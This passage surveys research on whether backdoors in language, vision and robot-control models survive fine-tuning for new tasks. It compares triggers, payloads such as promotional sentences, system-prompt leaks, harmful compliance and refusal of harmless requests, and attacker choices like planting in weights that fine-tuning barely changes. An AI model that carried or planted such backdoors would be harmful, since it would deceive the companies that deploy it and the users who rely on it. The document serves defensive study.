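In Cui and colleagues' experiments with P-Trojan, the victim's training data was mathematics and code, but the researchers still tested the trigger on film reviews. A company that turns a downloaded model into a support assistant or a robot controller needs to know whether the trigger works in that new role.

Several papers report backdoors that work on "unknown downstream tasks", but phrases like this refer to two different experiments. In the first, researchers fine-tune the poisoned model on clean data for a new use and then try the trigger. In the second, they leave the weights unchanged and give the poisoned model a new kind of input. Only the first measures survival, because nothing in the second could have erased the backdoor. The second is still relevant to a victim who uses the model as downloaded.

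### Customer tickets: tested without fine-tuning

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, planted backdoors in four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. The trigger is a style of writing, such as that of the Bible or a legal document. The backdoor makes the model add a fixed sentence promoting a website to an otherwise normal answer.

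They then gave the models 200 customer-support tickets, some rewritten in the trigger style. They did not fine-tune the models on tickets, so they did not test whether the backdoors would survive it. The table compares success rates on Alpaca and on tickets. The second number in each cell is the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that produced the promotional sentence.

| Trigger style and model | Alpaca | Customer tickets |
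|---|---|---|
| Biblical, Llama 3.1 | 96.0 / 1.0 | 100 / 2.5 |
| Biblical, Phi-4 | 96.5 / 0.5 | 97.0 / 1.5 |
| Legal, Llama 3.1 | 63.0 / 13.0 | 90.0 / 73.5 |
| Step-by-step, DeepSeek-14B | 97.0 / 6.5 | 95.0 / 36.5 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-14B | 60.5 / 11.5 | 98.5 / 97.5 |

The biblical style carried over very well and did little harm to the answers. Their similarity to reference answers, scored from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.015 of the unpoisoned models' scores.

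Some of the other success rates rose because the models began adding the sentence even without the trigger. With the legal style, Llama 3.1's success rate rose from 63.0% on Alpaca to 90.0% on tickets, but it also added the sentence to 73.5% of tickets without the trigger. The trigger therefore made less difference on tickets (16.5 points) than on Alpaca (50 points). With the ChatGPT style, an older attack that Wei and colleagues used for comparison, DeepSeek-14B added the sentence to nearly everything.

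Fine-tuning on a new kind of text can thus make a backdoor less selective instead of weakening it. Customer tickets may already sound somewhat formal, which would make them hard to tell apart from the legal style, though Wei and colleagues did not test this. A victim would quickly notice an assistant that promotes a website in three-quarters of its replies.

### From one classification task to another

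*Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of experiment. The trigger is a reworded instruction. When it accompanies a film review, the poisoned model answers "positive" even if the review is negative.

In the experiment without fine-tuning, they tried poisoned models on 15 other datasets, for tasks such as sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence implies another. They report high success rates, but counted any answer that matched the attacker's original label as a success, even if that label made no sense in the new task. For example, a news classifier that answered "positive" would count as a success, although it had malfunctioned without putting the story under a false topic.

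The instruction could also produce some of these answers without a backdoor. One of the triggers asks for an honest opinion of some reviews, and an unpoisoned model might well answer "positive" regardless of the text that followed. Giving the same instruction to an unpoisoned model would show how often this happens.

Xu and colleagues also describe an instruction written for film reviews as transferring to other datasets, but they tested this by poisoning each of those datasets directly with the instruction. An attacker can evidently reuse a good trigger, though no backdoor moved from one task to another in this test.

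They tested whether backdoors survive in FLAN-T5 using four classification tasks: film review sentiment, hate speech, emotions in tweets, and question type. They poisoned a model on one task and then fine-tuned it on clean data for another. The starting rates below were measured on the attacker's task, so the later ones presumably were too.

| Poisoned on | At release | After film reviews | After hate speech | After tweets | After questions |
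|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 99.3 | – | 78.9 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| Hate speech | 100 | 97.5 | – | 97.0 | 100 |
| Tweets | 88.5 | 73.9 | 80.3 | – | 84.7 |
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 99.8 | – |

Most of these backdoors lost little effectiveness. Xu and colleagues attribute this to such models' ability to learn many instructions without forgetting earlier ones. The victim's data also never include the attacker's instruction, so they don't teach the model to respond to it differently.

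They report no significant decrease, which understates the losses of 20 points in the first row and 15 in the third. The three largest losses all followed training on hate speech or film reviews, the two largest datasets, so the amount of training may have mattered more than the subject. They report clean accuracy only from before the second round of training, when the SST-2 model and an unpoisoned one both scored 95.6%.

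These results show that a label flip can survive training on a task with different labels, but not that it has any effect on the new task.

### A leak that partly survives news classification

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested a behaviour with no class label. Their backdoor makes a model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before a user's first message. The trigger is an input longer than a certain number of tokens.

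The backdoor was planted using CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, and the model was then fine-tuned on AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. The backdoor still triggered the leak about 40% of the time. Accuracy on AG News was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never contained the backdoor, so an accuracy test would not have warned the victim.

Before the fine-tuning, the leak rate rose with how far the input exceeded the trigger length, from 75% at one token past it to 100% at three. The drop to 40% is therefore larger if the later test used inputs well past that length than if it used inputs close to it.

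The drop may be due more to long stories in the victim's training data than to the change from code to news. Clean news data includes long inputs, though it never includes a rare trigger word such as "cf". In other experiments, Wen and colleagues used some AG News stories well under the trigger length and others well over it. If the victim's training data had the same mix, many examples would have met the trigger condition and taught the model to answer with a topic.

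One of their tests suggests such examples can matter. They mixed clean examples that met the trigger condition into the attacker's training data for a news classifier. As they increased these examples from 20 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 98.0% to 94.9% when the trigger was any length above a threshold, and from 96.9% to 78.1% when it was one exact length. A victim's news dataset could contain far more than 100 such stories. Repeating the experiment with a rare-word trigger would show how much of the loss came from the change of task.

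The paper also reports success rates above 99% on news classification, sentence inference and general-knowledge questions, and describes this as transfer across datasets. But each result appears to come from a separate model poisoned for that task, so the results show that the method works on several tasks, not that any one backdoor survived a change of task.

### Behaviours that appear only after fine-tuning

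In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave normally at release and start misbehaving once the victim fine-tunes them. In most of their tests, the misbehaviour needs no trigger in the input, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. Jin and colleagues used a version of this method, FAB, as a baseline for their image attack.

The attacker simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca and trains the released weights so that the unwanted behaviour appears after fine-tuning. The victim then fine-tunes the model for 2,000 steps on one of four datasets: general instructions (a version of Alpaca), code, mathematics or biomedical questions. The table gives the share of answers that showed the behaviour.

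| Behaviour and model | At release | General | Code | Mathematics | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a brand, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Mentions a brand, Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Mentions a brand if a keyword is present, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1 | – | 68.1 | 40.1 | 49.2 |
| Answers harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
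| The same, unpoisoned Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Refuses harmless requests, Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 | – |
| Refuses harmless requests, Phi-2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | – |

The version with a keyword is closest to an ordinary backdoor, except that it stays inactive until the victim fine-tunes the model. When the keyword was absent, the brand appeared in at most 0.4% of answers.

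The harmful-request results should be compared with those of an unpoisoned model, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens a model's safeguards. After training on code, even the unpoisoned model answered 42.7% of harmful requests.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured brand mentions and refusals on general questions, regardless of the victim's fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on mathematics might therefore mention the brand more or less often on mathematics problems than they measured. They tested the models' general ability at release, before the victim's fine-tuning. The 1-billion-parameter Llama with the brand behaviour scored 30.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 34.5% for the unpoisoned model.

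*Dormant Backdoor* criticizes recent attacks of this type for assuming access to data like the victim's. This is partly true of FAB. In the harmful-request test, 45% of the data the attacker used to keep the released model behaving normally came from the code, mathematics and biomedical datasets that victims later used. The brand test with Llama is a better example of an unforeseen use, since the attacker's data included none of those three datasets.

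### A matching proxy made the attack worse

Gloaguen and colleagues then changed the dataset the attacker uses to simulate fine-tuning. If a close match between the attacker's and victim's data always helped, the victim's own dataset would be the best choice. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 1B mentioned the brand.

| Attacker simulates fine-tuning on | Victim trains on biomedical questions | Victim trains on code | Victim trains on mathematics |
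|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 40.1 | 12.1 | 29.9 |
| Biomedical questions | 2.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Code | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics | 14.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

General instructions worked best against every victim, and each specialised dataset worked worst against a victim who used that same dataset. Gloaguen and colleagues credit the breadth of the general instructions, which could explain the first result but not the second.

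The behaviour also does not seem to depend on the content of the victim's data in the way an ordinary backdoor does. When the researchers added random noise to the released weights, without any fine-tuning, the model mentioned the brand in up to 99.1% of answers. Almost any large enough change to the weights may bring the behaviour out, and the victim's data can then suppress it again. Training on general instructions seems to suppress it almost completely, probably because the victim's examples include answers to similar questions that do not mention the brand.

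The victim's training settings mattered at least as much as the choice of dataset. With training on biomedical questions at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, brand mentions reached 43.6%, averaged over five runs. They reached only 4.8% at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.6% at 10 × 10⁻⁵. The lowest rate may change the weights too little to bring out the behaviour, while the highest may overwrite it.

LoRA also reduced the figure, to 8.8%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA protected a rare-word backdoor because most of the model's weights stayed frozen, but the behaviour here depends on the victim changing those weights. Longer training had a smaller effect on the biomedical figure, which fell from 43.6% to 31.1% with five times as many steps, although the mathematics figure fell from 26.1% to 8.2%.

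### Robots that fail when an object is in view

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The trigger is an everyday object in the scene, such as a blue mug. The method, INFUSE, plants the backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least.

Researchers planted backdoors in three models using one set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated environment for robot arms. Acting as the victims, they then fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on clean data from four other sets of LIBERO tasks, and SpatialVLA on clean data from Bridge, a separate robot dataset. They also tested OpenVLA on a real robot arm.

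The task columns below give the average share of tasks completed after fine-tuning. The last two columns give attack success rates for INFUSE and for BadVLA, an earlier attack.

| Victim's model and tasks | Unpoisoned, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | INFUSE success | BadVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4 | 95.0 | 3.1 | 95.3 | 31.7 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8 | 90.7 | 8.2 | 85.9 | 45.2 |
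| SpatialVLA, Bridge | 42.7 | 40.8 | 0.7 | 91.7 | 39.4 |
| OpenVLA, real robot | 29.3 | 28.3 | 5.3 | 79.8 | 36.6 |

These are genuine survival tests, and they measure the trigger's effect on the victim's own tasks. They also show a much smaller loss than most of the language experiments. Zhou and colleagues' success rate, however, counts only failure:

success rate = (1 − A_t / C_t) × (A / C), up to a maximum of 100%

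A and A_t are the shares of tasks that the attacked model completes without and with the trigger, and C and C_t are the same shares for the unpoisoned model. Dropping a cup, freezing and moving to the wrong place all count equally as failures, so the score does not show whether the robot made the particular movements the attacker trained the model towards.

The formula can also give a positive score when the trigger does nothing. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes most. On one set of tasks, that model completed 76.0% without the trigger and 77.5% with it. Its attack success rate was still 15.3%, because it performed worse than the unpoisoned model with or without the trigger. Some of BadVLA's 31.7% has the same cause, so the real gap between the two attacks is probably wider. However, BadVLA's design assumes that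 the attacker can influence the victim's fine-tuning, which these tests did not allow.

Zhou and colleagues say that INFUSE survives arbitrary fine-tuning, but the attacker in their tests knew something about the later fine-tuning data. To find the stable parts of OpenVLA, they measured how its weights changed during fine-tuning on the same four LIBERO task sets and on real-robot data. An attacker with other data might still have chosen the same parts, since the weights of the vision and language components changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the components that produce movements. The Bridge test also supports this, if the attacker did not use Bridge data to choose the parts of SpatialVLA.

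The choice of which parts of the model to backdoor affected the success rate more than any other factor tested. The average success rate was 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% for one spread over the whole model, and 10.8% for one in the parts that change most. All three cases used the same attacker's tasks and the same victims, so the mismatch between the attacker's and victims' tasks was identical.

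### Do behaviours without a class label cross tasks more easily?

A backdoor that changes a label to "positive" has no obvious effect on a coding assistant. But a language model can add a sentence, refuse a request or reveal its instructions in almost any application, so a backdoor that triggers one of these behaviours does not depend on the new task having a particular target class. Fine-tuning can still remove the backdoor.

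The survival tests do not clearly show that leaks resist forgetting better than label flips. Xu and colleagues' label flips still worked 74% to 100% of the time after training on another task, while the success rate of Wen and colleagues' leak fell to about 40%. But Xu and colleagues seem to have tested the flips on the attacker's original task, and the leak's trigger probably also occurred in the victim's clean data. The training-data leak in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, by contrast, kept working as the victim trained longer.

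Xu and colleagues also poisoned models to give an empty answer or a fixed hostile sentence. With Llama 2, the fixed sentences appeared in 92.8% and 95.8% of tests. They did not fine-tune these models further, so we do not know whether the fixed answers would have lasted longer than the label flips.

Behaviours without a label also differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues used similar training settings to give Llama 3.2 1B either the brand behaviour or the refusals. After the victim fine-tuned the model on mathematics, it mentioned the brand in 27.5% of answers or refused 25.2% of requests. After fine-tuning on code, the rates were 11.3% and 0.7%. Refusals conflict directly with training that rewards answers, but a model can mention a brand while still answering the question.

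How much of a planted behaviour survives can depend heavily on the victim's fine-tuning data. One variant of Phi-2 refused 95.8% of harmless requests at release, so the behaviour was not hidden. It still refused 76.7% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but only 16.5% after fine-tuning on code. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that learning mathematics conflicts less with refusing ordinary questions than learning code does.

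To isolate the effect of the behaviour, researchers could plant two backdoors with the same trigger in separate copies of one model, one that flips a label and one that adds a fixed sentence. They would make the two equally strong at release and fine-tune both copies on the same unrelated data. Testing the copies on the attacker's task would show which backdoor fine-tuning removes faster, and testing them on the victim's task would show which is still useful to the attacker. None of these five studies made that comparison.

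## Why a wrong guess about the task weakens a backdoor

When a trigger stops working after fine-tuning, we cannot tell why from the success rate alone. A mismatch between the attacker's data and the victim's can break a backdoor in at least five ways, and several may affect the same model.

| What goes wrong | What researchers would see if this were the cause |
|---|---|
| The victim's gradients oppose the backdoor | The poisoning loss rises mainly on steps where the two gradients conflict, and removing the conflicting part of each step saves the backdoor |
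| Fine-tuning overwrites features that the backdoor shares with the victim's task | The trigger no longer produces its old internal representation, and restoring the changed layers makes it work again |
| The model loses the link between the trigger's representation and the target class | The representation is intact, and putting the attacker's old task head back makes the trigger work again |
| The trigger does not work on the victim's kind of input | The trigger already fails on those inputs before any fine-tuning on that kind of data |
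| Longer inputs dilute the trigger | The trigger works again in the same fine-tuned model when the input is shorter or contains more triggers |

Opposing gradients and overwritten features are largely two descriptions of the same damage. Fine-tuning changes features only through gradients, so when many small steps erase a backdoor, the inner product in the one-step formula must have been negative during much of fine-tuning. Researchers can measure gradients to find when the damage happens and restore layers to find where it happens. Large steps are an exception because they can overshoot and damage a backdoor even when the gradients do not conflict.

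### Telling the causes apart

A quick way to narrow down the causes is to test the trigger on both the attacker's inputs and the victim's, before and after fine-tuning. In Raghuram and colleagues' test with FLAN-T5, switching from SST-2 to Yelp reviews lowered the trigger's success rate by 63 points before any clean training, and fine-tuning on Yelp lowered it by another 31. Yelp reviews are also longer, so dilution may explain part of the 63-point drop. In the digit test by Jin and colleagues, changing the test images to handwritten digits was enough to disable the trigger, even though the victim had fine-tuned only on house numbers.

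If the victim's classes differ from the attacker's, researchers have to look inside the network. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) developed useful methods for this in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, although they did not study backdoors. They trained image classifiers on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and then on the other five, with a separate head for each task. The early layers hardly changed during the second task, while the later layers changed a great deal. Resetting the later layers to their values from before the second task recovered much more accuracy on the original classes than resetting the early layers did.

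The same reset would work on a poisoned model. Resetting every layer would recreate the model the attacker released, so the test is to find the smallest block of layers that revives the trigger when reset. If restoring the old head alone revives it, the features survived and only their link to the class was missing. This is probably true of Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign detector, because its neurons still responded to the yellow square.

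Researchers could also train a simple classifier to recognise triggered inputs from the model's internal representations. With text, however, the classifier could detect the trigger word "cf" after the backdoor is gone, because the word has its own embedding even in an unpoisoned model. Running the same test on an unpoisoned model, after the same fine-tuning, would show how much of the signal comes from the word itself.

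### How far the victim's model can drift from the simulation

The attack by Jin and colleagues relies on simulated victims, so it matters how closely a simulation matches the real fine-tuning run. They derive a limit on how much the simulated and real models can differ.

Write θ_t for the victim's weights after t training steps and φ_t for the simulated model's weights. The victim's loss has gradient g, the proxy loss has gradient s, and both models use the learning rate η:

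θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η g(θ_t)

φ_{t+1} = φ_t − η s(φ_t)

Let d_t be the distance between the two sets of weights, ‖θ_t − φ_t‖, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The derivation needs two assumptions about the region the models pass through:

- At any given weights w, the two gradients differ by at most ρ, so ‖g(w) − s(w)‖ ≤ ρ. This is the mismatch between proxy and victim data.
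- The victim's gradient changes smoothly. Between any two sets of weights a and b, it changes by at most L times the distance between them, so ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖.

Subtracting one update from the other, then adding and subtracting g(φ_t), gives

θ_{t+1} − φ_{t+1} = (θ_t − φ_t) − η[g(θ_t) − g(φ_t)] − η[g(φ_t) − s(φ_t)]

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The first bracket has length at most L d_t and the second at most ρ, so

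d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + ηL) d_t + ηρ

Each step can therefore add a new error of ηρ and enlarge the existing error by a factor of 1 + ηL. If the models start with the same weights, d_0 is zero, and after T steps

d_T ≤ ηρ[1 + (1 + ηL) + … + (1 + ηL)^{T−1}] = (ρ/L)((1 + ηL)^T − 1)

To connect this distance to the backdoor, take a triggered input and let its margin be the target class's score minus the highest other score in the simulated model. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance d changes the list of class scores by at most C × d, where C is a sensitivity constant. The gap between two scores can then change by at most √2 × C × d. The backdoor is certain to work on that input in the victim's model if

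margin > √2 × C × (ρ/L)((1 + ηL)^T − 1)

The table uses L = 1, η = 0.01 and C = 1.

| Gradient mismatch ρ | Steps T | Greatest possible distance | Margin that guarantees survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 2,100 | about 3,000 |

If the mismatch is five times as large, the margin must also be five times as large. But taking ten times as many steps makes the guarantee practically useless, because the bound allows errors to compound at every step.

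The condition is sufficient for survival but not necessary, so failing it is no evidence that the backdoor will disappear. For example, with ρ = 0.5 and 100 steps, a trigger with a margin of 1 fails the condition but could easily survive. The bound covers the worst case, in which the gradient differences keep pushing the weights in the same direction and that direction reduces the margin as fast as possible. Since ρ measures only the size of the mismatch, the actual drift could just as well leave the margin unchanged or increase it.

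The models also rarely start with the same weights, because a new task head is usually initialized randomly and the attacker changes the model after running the simulations. A starting distance of d_0 adds (1 + ηL)^T d_0 to the bound, so a distance of 0.1 would add 0.27 in the 100-step examples.

Both models must also have the same structure, including the head, so the bound does not cover a victim with a different number of classes, as in Jin and colleagues' own test with two collections of aerial images. The bound also compares the two models on the same input, so it gives no guarantee if the trigger starts with little or no margin on the victim's kind of image. Jin and colleagues do not report measured values for ρ, L or C, and they say the theory does not explain how fine-tuning activates their backdoor.

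### Does a network forget more when the next task is similar?

Research on forgetting suggests that a more distant task does not always do more damage to a backdoor, even though the bound gets worse as the proxy moves away from the victim's data.

Ramasesh and colleagues found examples of both patterns. After learning to tell two objects apart, a network forgot less if it next learned another pair of objects than if it learned a pair of animals. But when a network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, later training on objects hurt the object classes more than the animal classes.

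The proposed explanation is that similarity between tasks depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data. The four-class task made the network represent animals and objects differently, so training on objects interfered less with the animal classes. The two-class task did not require it to separate them. A further test blended images from the original task with images from a dissimilar one, and forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

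A simplified version of their network shows why. Suppose the features stay fixed after the original task and only the final weights change. One training step then changes the score for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) e(x′)

The sum runs over the new training examples x′. Θ(x, x′) measures the overlap between the features of x and x′ as their dot product. The error signal e(x′) is the rate at which the loss changes with the score for x′. If the old and new inputs share no features, Θ is zero and the network forgets nothing. If the new task repeats the old data, the overlap is large but the training reinforces the old answers. Intermediate tasks share enough features with the old task to change the old answers, but they don't train the network to keep them.

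Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, reached a similar conclusion from geometry. They assume a linear model with more weights than each task needs, that some set of weights solves both tasks perfectly, and that training on each task continues until its error is zero. They measure similarity by the angles between the directions in which the two tasks' inputs vary. With a single angle θ and one round of training on each task, forgetting is at most

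½ cos²θ sin²θ

This is zero at 0° and 90°, and reaches its maximum of 0.125 at 45°.

For example, suppose a model with weights (1, 0) correctly outputs 1 for the old input (1, 0). If the new input is (0, 1), at a right angle to the old one, training changes only the second weight, and the output for the old input stays at 1. If the new input is (0.71, 0.71), at 45° to the old one, and should produce 0, the smallest correction changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5). The output for the old input then falls to 0.5, even though the weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks.

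When training alternates between the two tasks many times, small angles become the worst case. This matters less for a backdoor because training after release does not include the attacker's triggered examples.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that the intermediate peak depends on how much spare capacity the model has. They also used linear regression, and created the second task by randomly rotating a share α of the input dimensions without changing the correct answers, so a larger α makes the tasks less similar. The table gives their normalised worst-case forgetting at the two extremes of capacity.

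| Share of dimensions rotated, α | Very large spare capacity, α²(1 − α)² | No spare capacity, 2α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.035 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

With plenty of capacity, a random rotation tends to put the new inputs nearly at right angles to the old ones, where they do little harm, but with few dimensions available, even a random rotation leaves considerable overlap. Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks trained on 28-pixel-wide digit images with a scrambled square of pixels in the middle. A network with layers 400 units wide forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across. In a network only 20 units wide, forgetting peaked less sharply, and very different tasks caused about as much of it as intermediate ones.

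*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) studies models that see each example only once. Its upper bounds on forgetting never fall as the gap between the tasks' best weights grows, and experiments with neural networks showed the same general trend. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bound cannot capture a peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity. A higher bound allows more forgetting but does not require it, so neither their bounds nor Jin and colleagues' bound contradicts the studies that found a peak.

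Two tasks can be similar in the features they need or in their readout, which is how the network combines those features into an answer. For example, sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into small and large can use the same features with different readouts. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied these two kinds of similarity separately in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* by training one network to imitate two others in turn. When they held one kind constant and varied the other, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of similarity.

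The effect of task similarity also depended on when forgetting was measured. Forgetting had the lowest peak during training when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts, but it was lowest in the long run when exactly the same task was repeated. A very similar task could cause a large temporary loss that later training corrected. A backdoor may not recover in this way, because clean data do not normally train the network to respond to the trigger.

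### What changes when the new data never contain the trigger

In these studies, a very similar task has similar answers for similar inputs. A backdoor breaks this pattern, since "cf" may be the only difference between a review the model should call negative and one it should call positive. The finding that very similar tasks cause little forgetting therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive.

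The trigger's absence from clean data does give the backdoor some protection. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a theoretical result that a network forgets a feature when it reappears strongly in the new data but is unrelated to the new labels. A rare trigger word does not reappear, but a common word or grammatical structure used as a trigger may.

In work on image backdoors, *Fine-Pruning* (2018) argues that clean inputs do not activate the neurons responsible for a backdoor, so these neurons receive almost no gradient and fine-tuning leaves them largely unchanged. *BAN* (2024) similarly argues that ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors because clean data do not activate them. If a backdoor consisted entirely of neurons that clean inputs do not activate, the attacker's choice of proxy data would hardly affect its survival. The large losses in the text experiments suggest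 that many backdoors also depend on layers that clean inputs use.

The simplified network from Ramasesh and colleagues can be extended to show the difference. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed list of numbers h to an input's features. Its push towards the target class is then h multiplied entry by entry by the final weights and added up. One step of clean training changes that push by

−η Σ e(x′) (h · g(x′))

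where g(x′) is the list of features for a clean example. If h shares nothing with the features of clean inputs, the push never changes. If h resembles the features of praise, training on clean reviews can strengthen or weaken it. In a real network the features change as well, so even a separate trigger has less protection than this.

Measurements of real backdoors fall between these cases. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified gradients at right angles to the clean task's gradients as a key characteristic of backdoors. At exactly 90°, a small step of clean training would leave the poisoning loss almost unchanged. But Cui and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.20 for plain data poisoning, whereas a right angle would give zero, and gradients that start at right angles may not stay that way. *Rethinking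 Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a systematic comparison in which defences did particularly badly against attacks whose gradients were further from a right angle. This is consistent with P-Trojan, where the poisoning and clean gradients were more closely aligned and the backdoor lasted longer.

### A distant task can leave a backdoor intact but unusable

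If the victim's task uses completely different features, clean training is unlikely to disturb the backdoor, but the attacker may still be unable to use it. The studies by Ramasesh and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues keep the original head to test how much the network remembers about the original task. A victim normally throws the attacker's head away, so the network could forget nothing by the studies' measure and still give the attacker no way to produce the intended answer.

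For example, a trigger that imitates praise has little effect on a spam filter whose new head gives no weight to praise. Putting the old sentiment head back would show whether the backdoor had survived, but only a researcher can do that.

The new head may also weaken the backdoor. Ramasesh and colleagues found that training only the new head for up to five passes before training the rest of the network reduced forgetting. They suggest that an untrained head and the layers beneath it adjust to each other in ways that contribute to forgetting. If the same happens to backdoors, a victim who trains the whole network at once with a random head could weaken a backdoor more than one who trains the head first, even on the same data.

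It is also hard to predict which tasks are distant for a particular network. A language model may use many of the same weights to read mathematics problems and film reviews, even though they have little in common. That could be why training on mathematics and code nearly erased the backdoor planted by plain data poisoning in Cui and colleagues' smallest model.

Most existing comparisons change the amount of training or the length of the inputs along with the task. Ramasesh and colleagues' blending method could provide a better test. Researchers could poison a model on one task, then fine-tune copies on blends of that task and a second one, using the same number of steps and learning rate for each. They could then test the trigger on the attacker's original inputs, with the head from before fine-tuning, to see whether damage to the backdoor also peaks at intermediate similarity.

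### A close task can preserve a backdoor or erase it

When a poisoned model already performs the victim's task well, fine-tuning may change it too little to remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that poisoned models often stayed in a region where the poisoning loss was low, even after fine-tuning on all the available clean data. Zhao, Xie and colleagues' work on narrow basins shows that this region is not always wide enough for a backdoor to survive fine-tuning.

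Fine-tuning data that resembles the poisoning data can also preserve a backdoor by reinforcing the features the backdoor uses. For example, a classifier might score a review by multiplying the amount of praise in it by a weight, and call the review positive if the score is above zero. A negative review has a praise value of −2. One type of trigger adds 4 to the score through a separate feature, while another adds 4 to the praise value itself. Further training on clean reviews might then raise the weight on praise from 1 to 3, making the model more confident about ordinary reviews.

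| Trigger | Score of the negative review at release | Score after clean sentiment training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a separate feature | 1 × (−2) + 4 = 2 | 3 × (−2) + 4 = −2 |
| Imitates praise | 1 × (−2 + 4) = 2 | 3 × (−2 + 4) = 6 |

Both triggers work at release, but only the one that imitates praise still works after fine-tuning. The other trigger's separate feature is as strong as before, so the model has not forgotten it, but the evidence in the review now outweighs it. Researchers could check for this in a real model by measuring how much the trigger changes the score, not only how many answers it flips.

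The result also depends on what the model learns from the clean data about inputs that closely resemble the attacker's. In the aerial test, clean copies of the poisoned images erased Jin and colleagues' backdoor. But replayed film reviews helped P-Trojan survive, perhaps because its trigger was consistent with the sentiment task.
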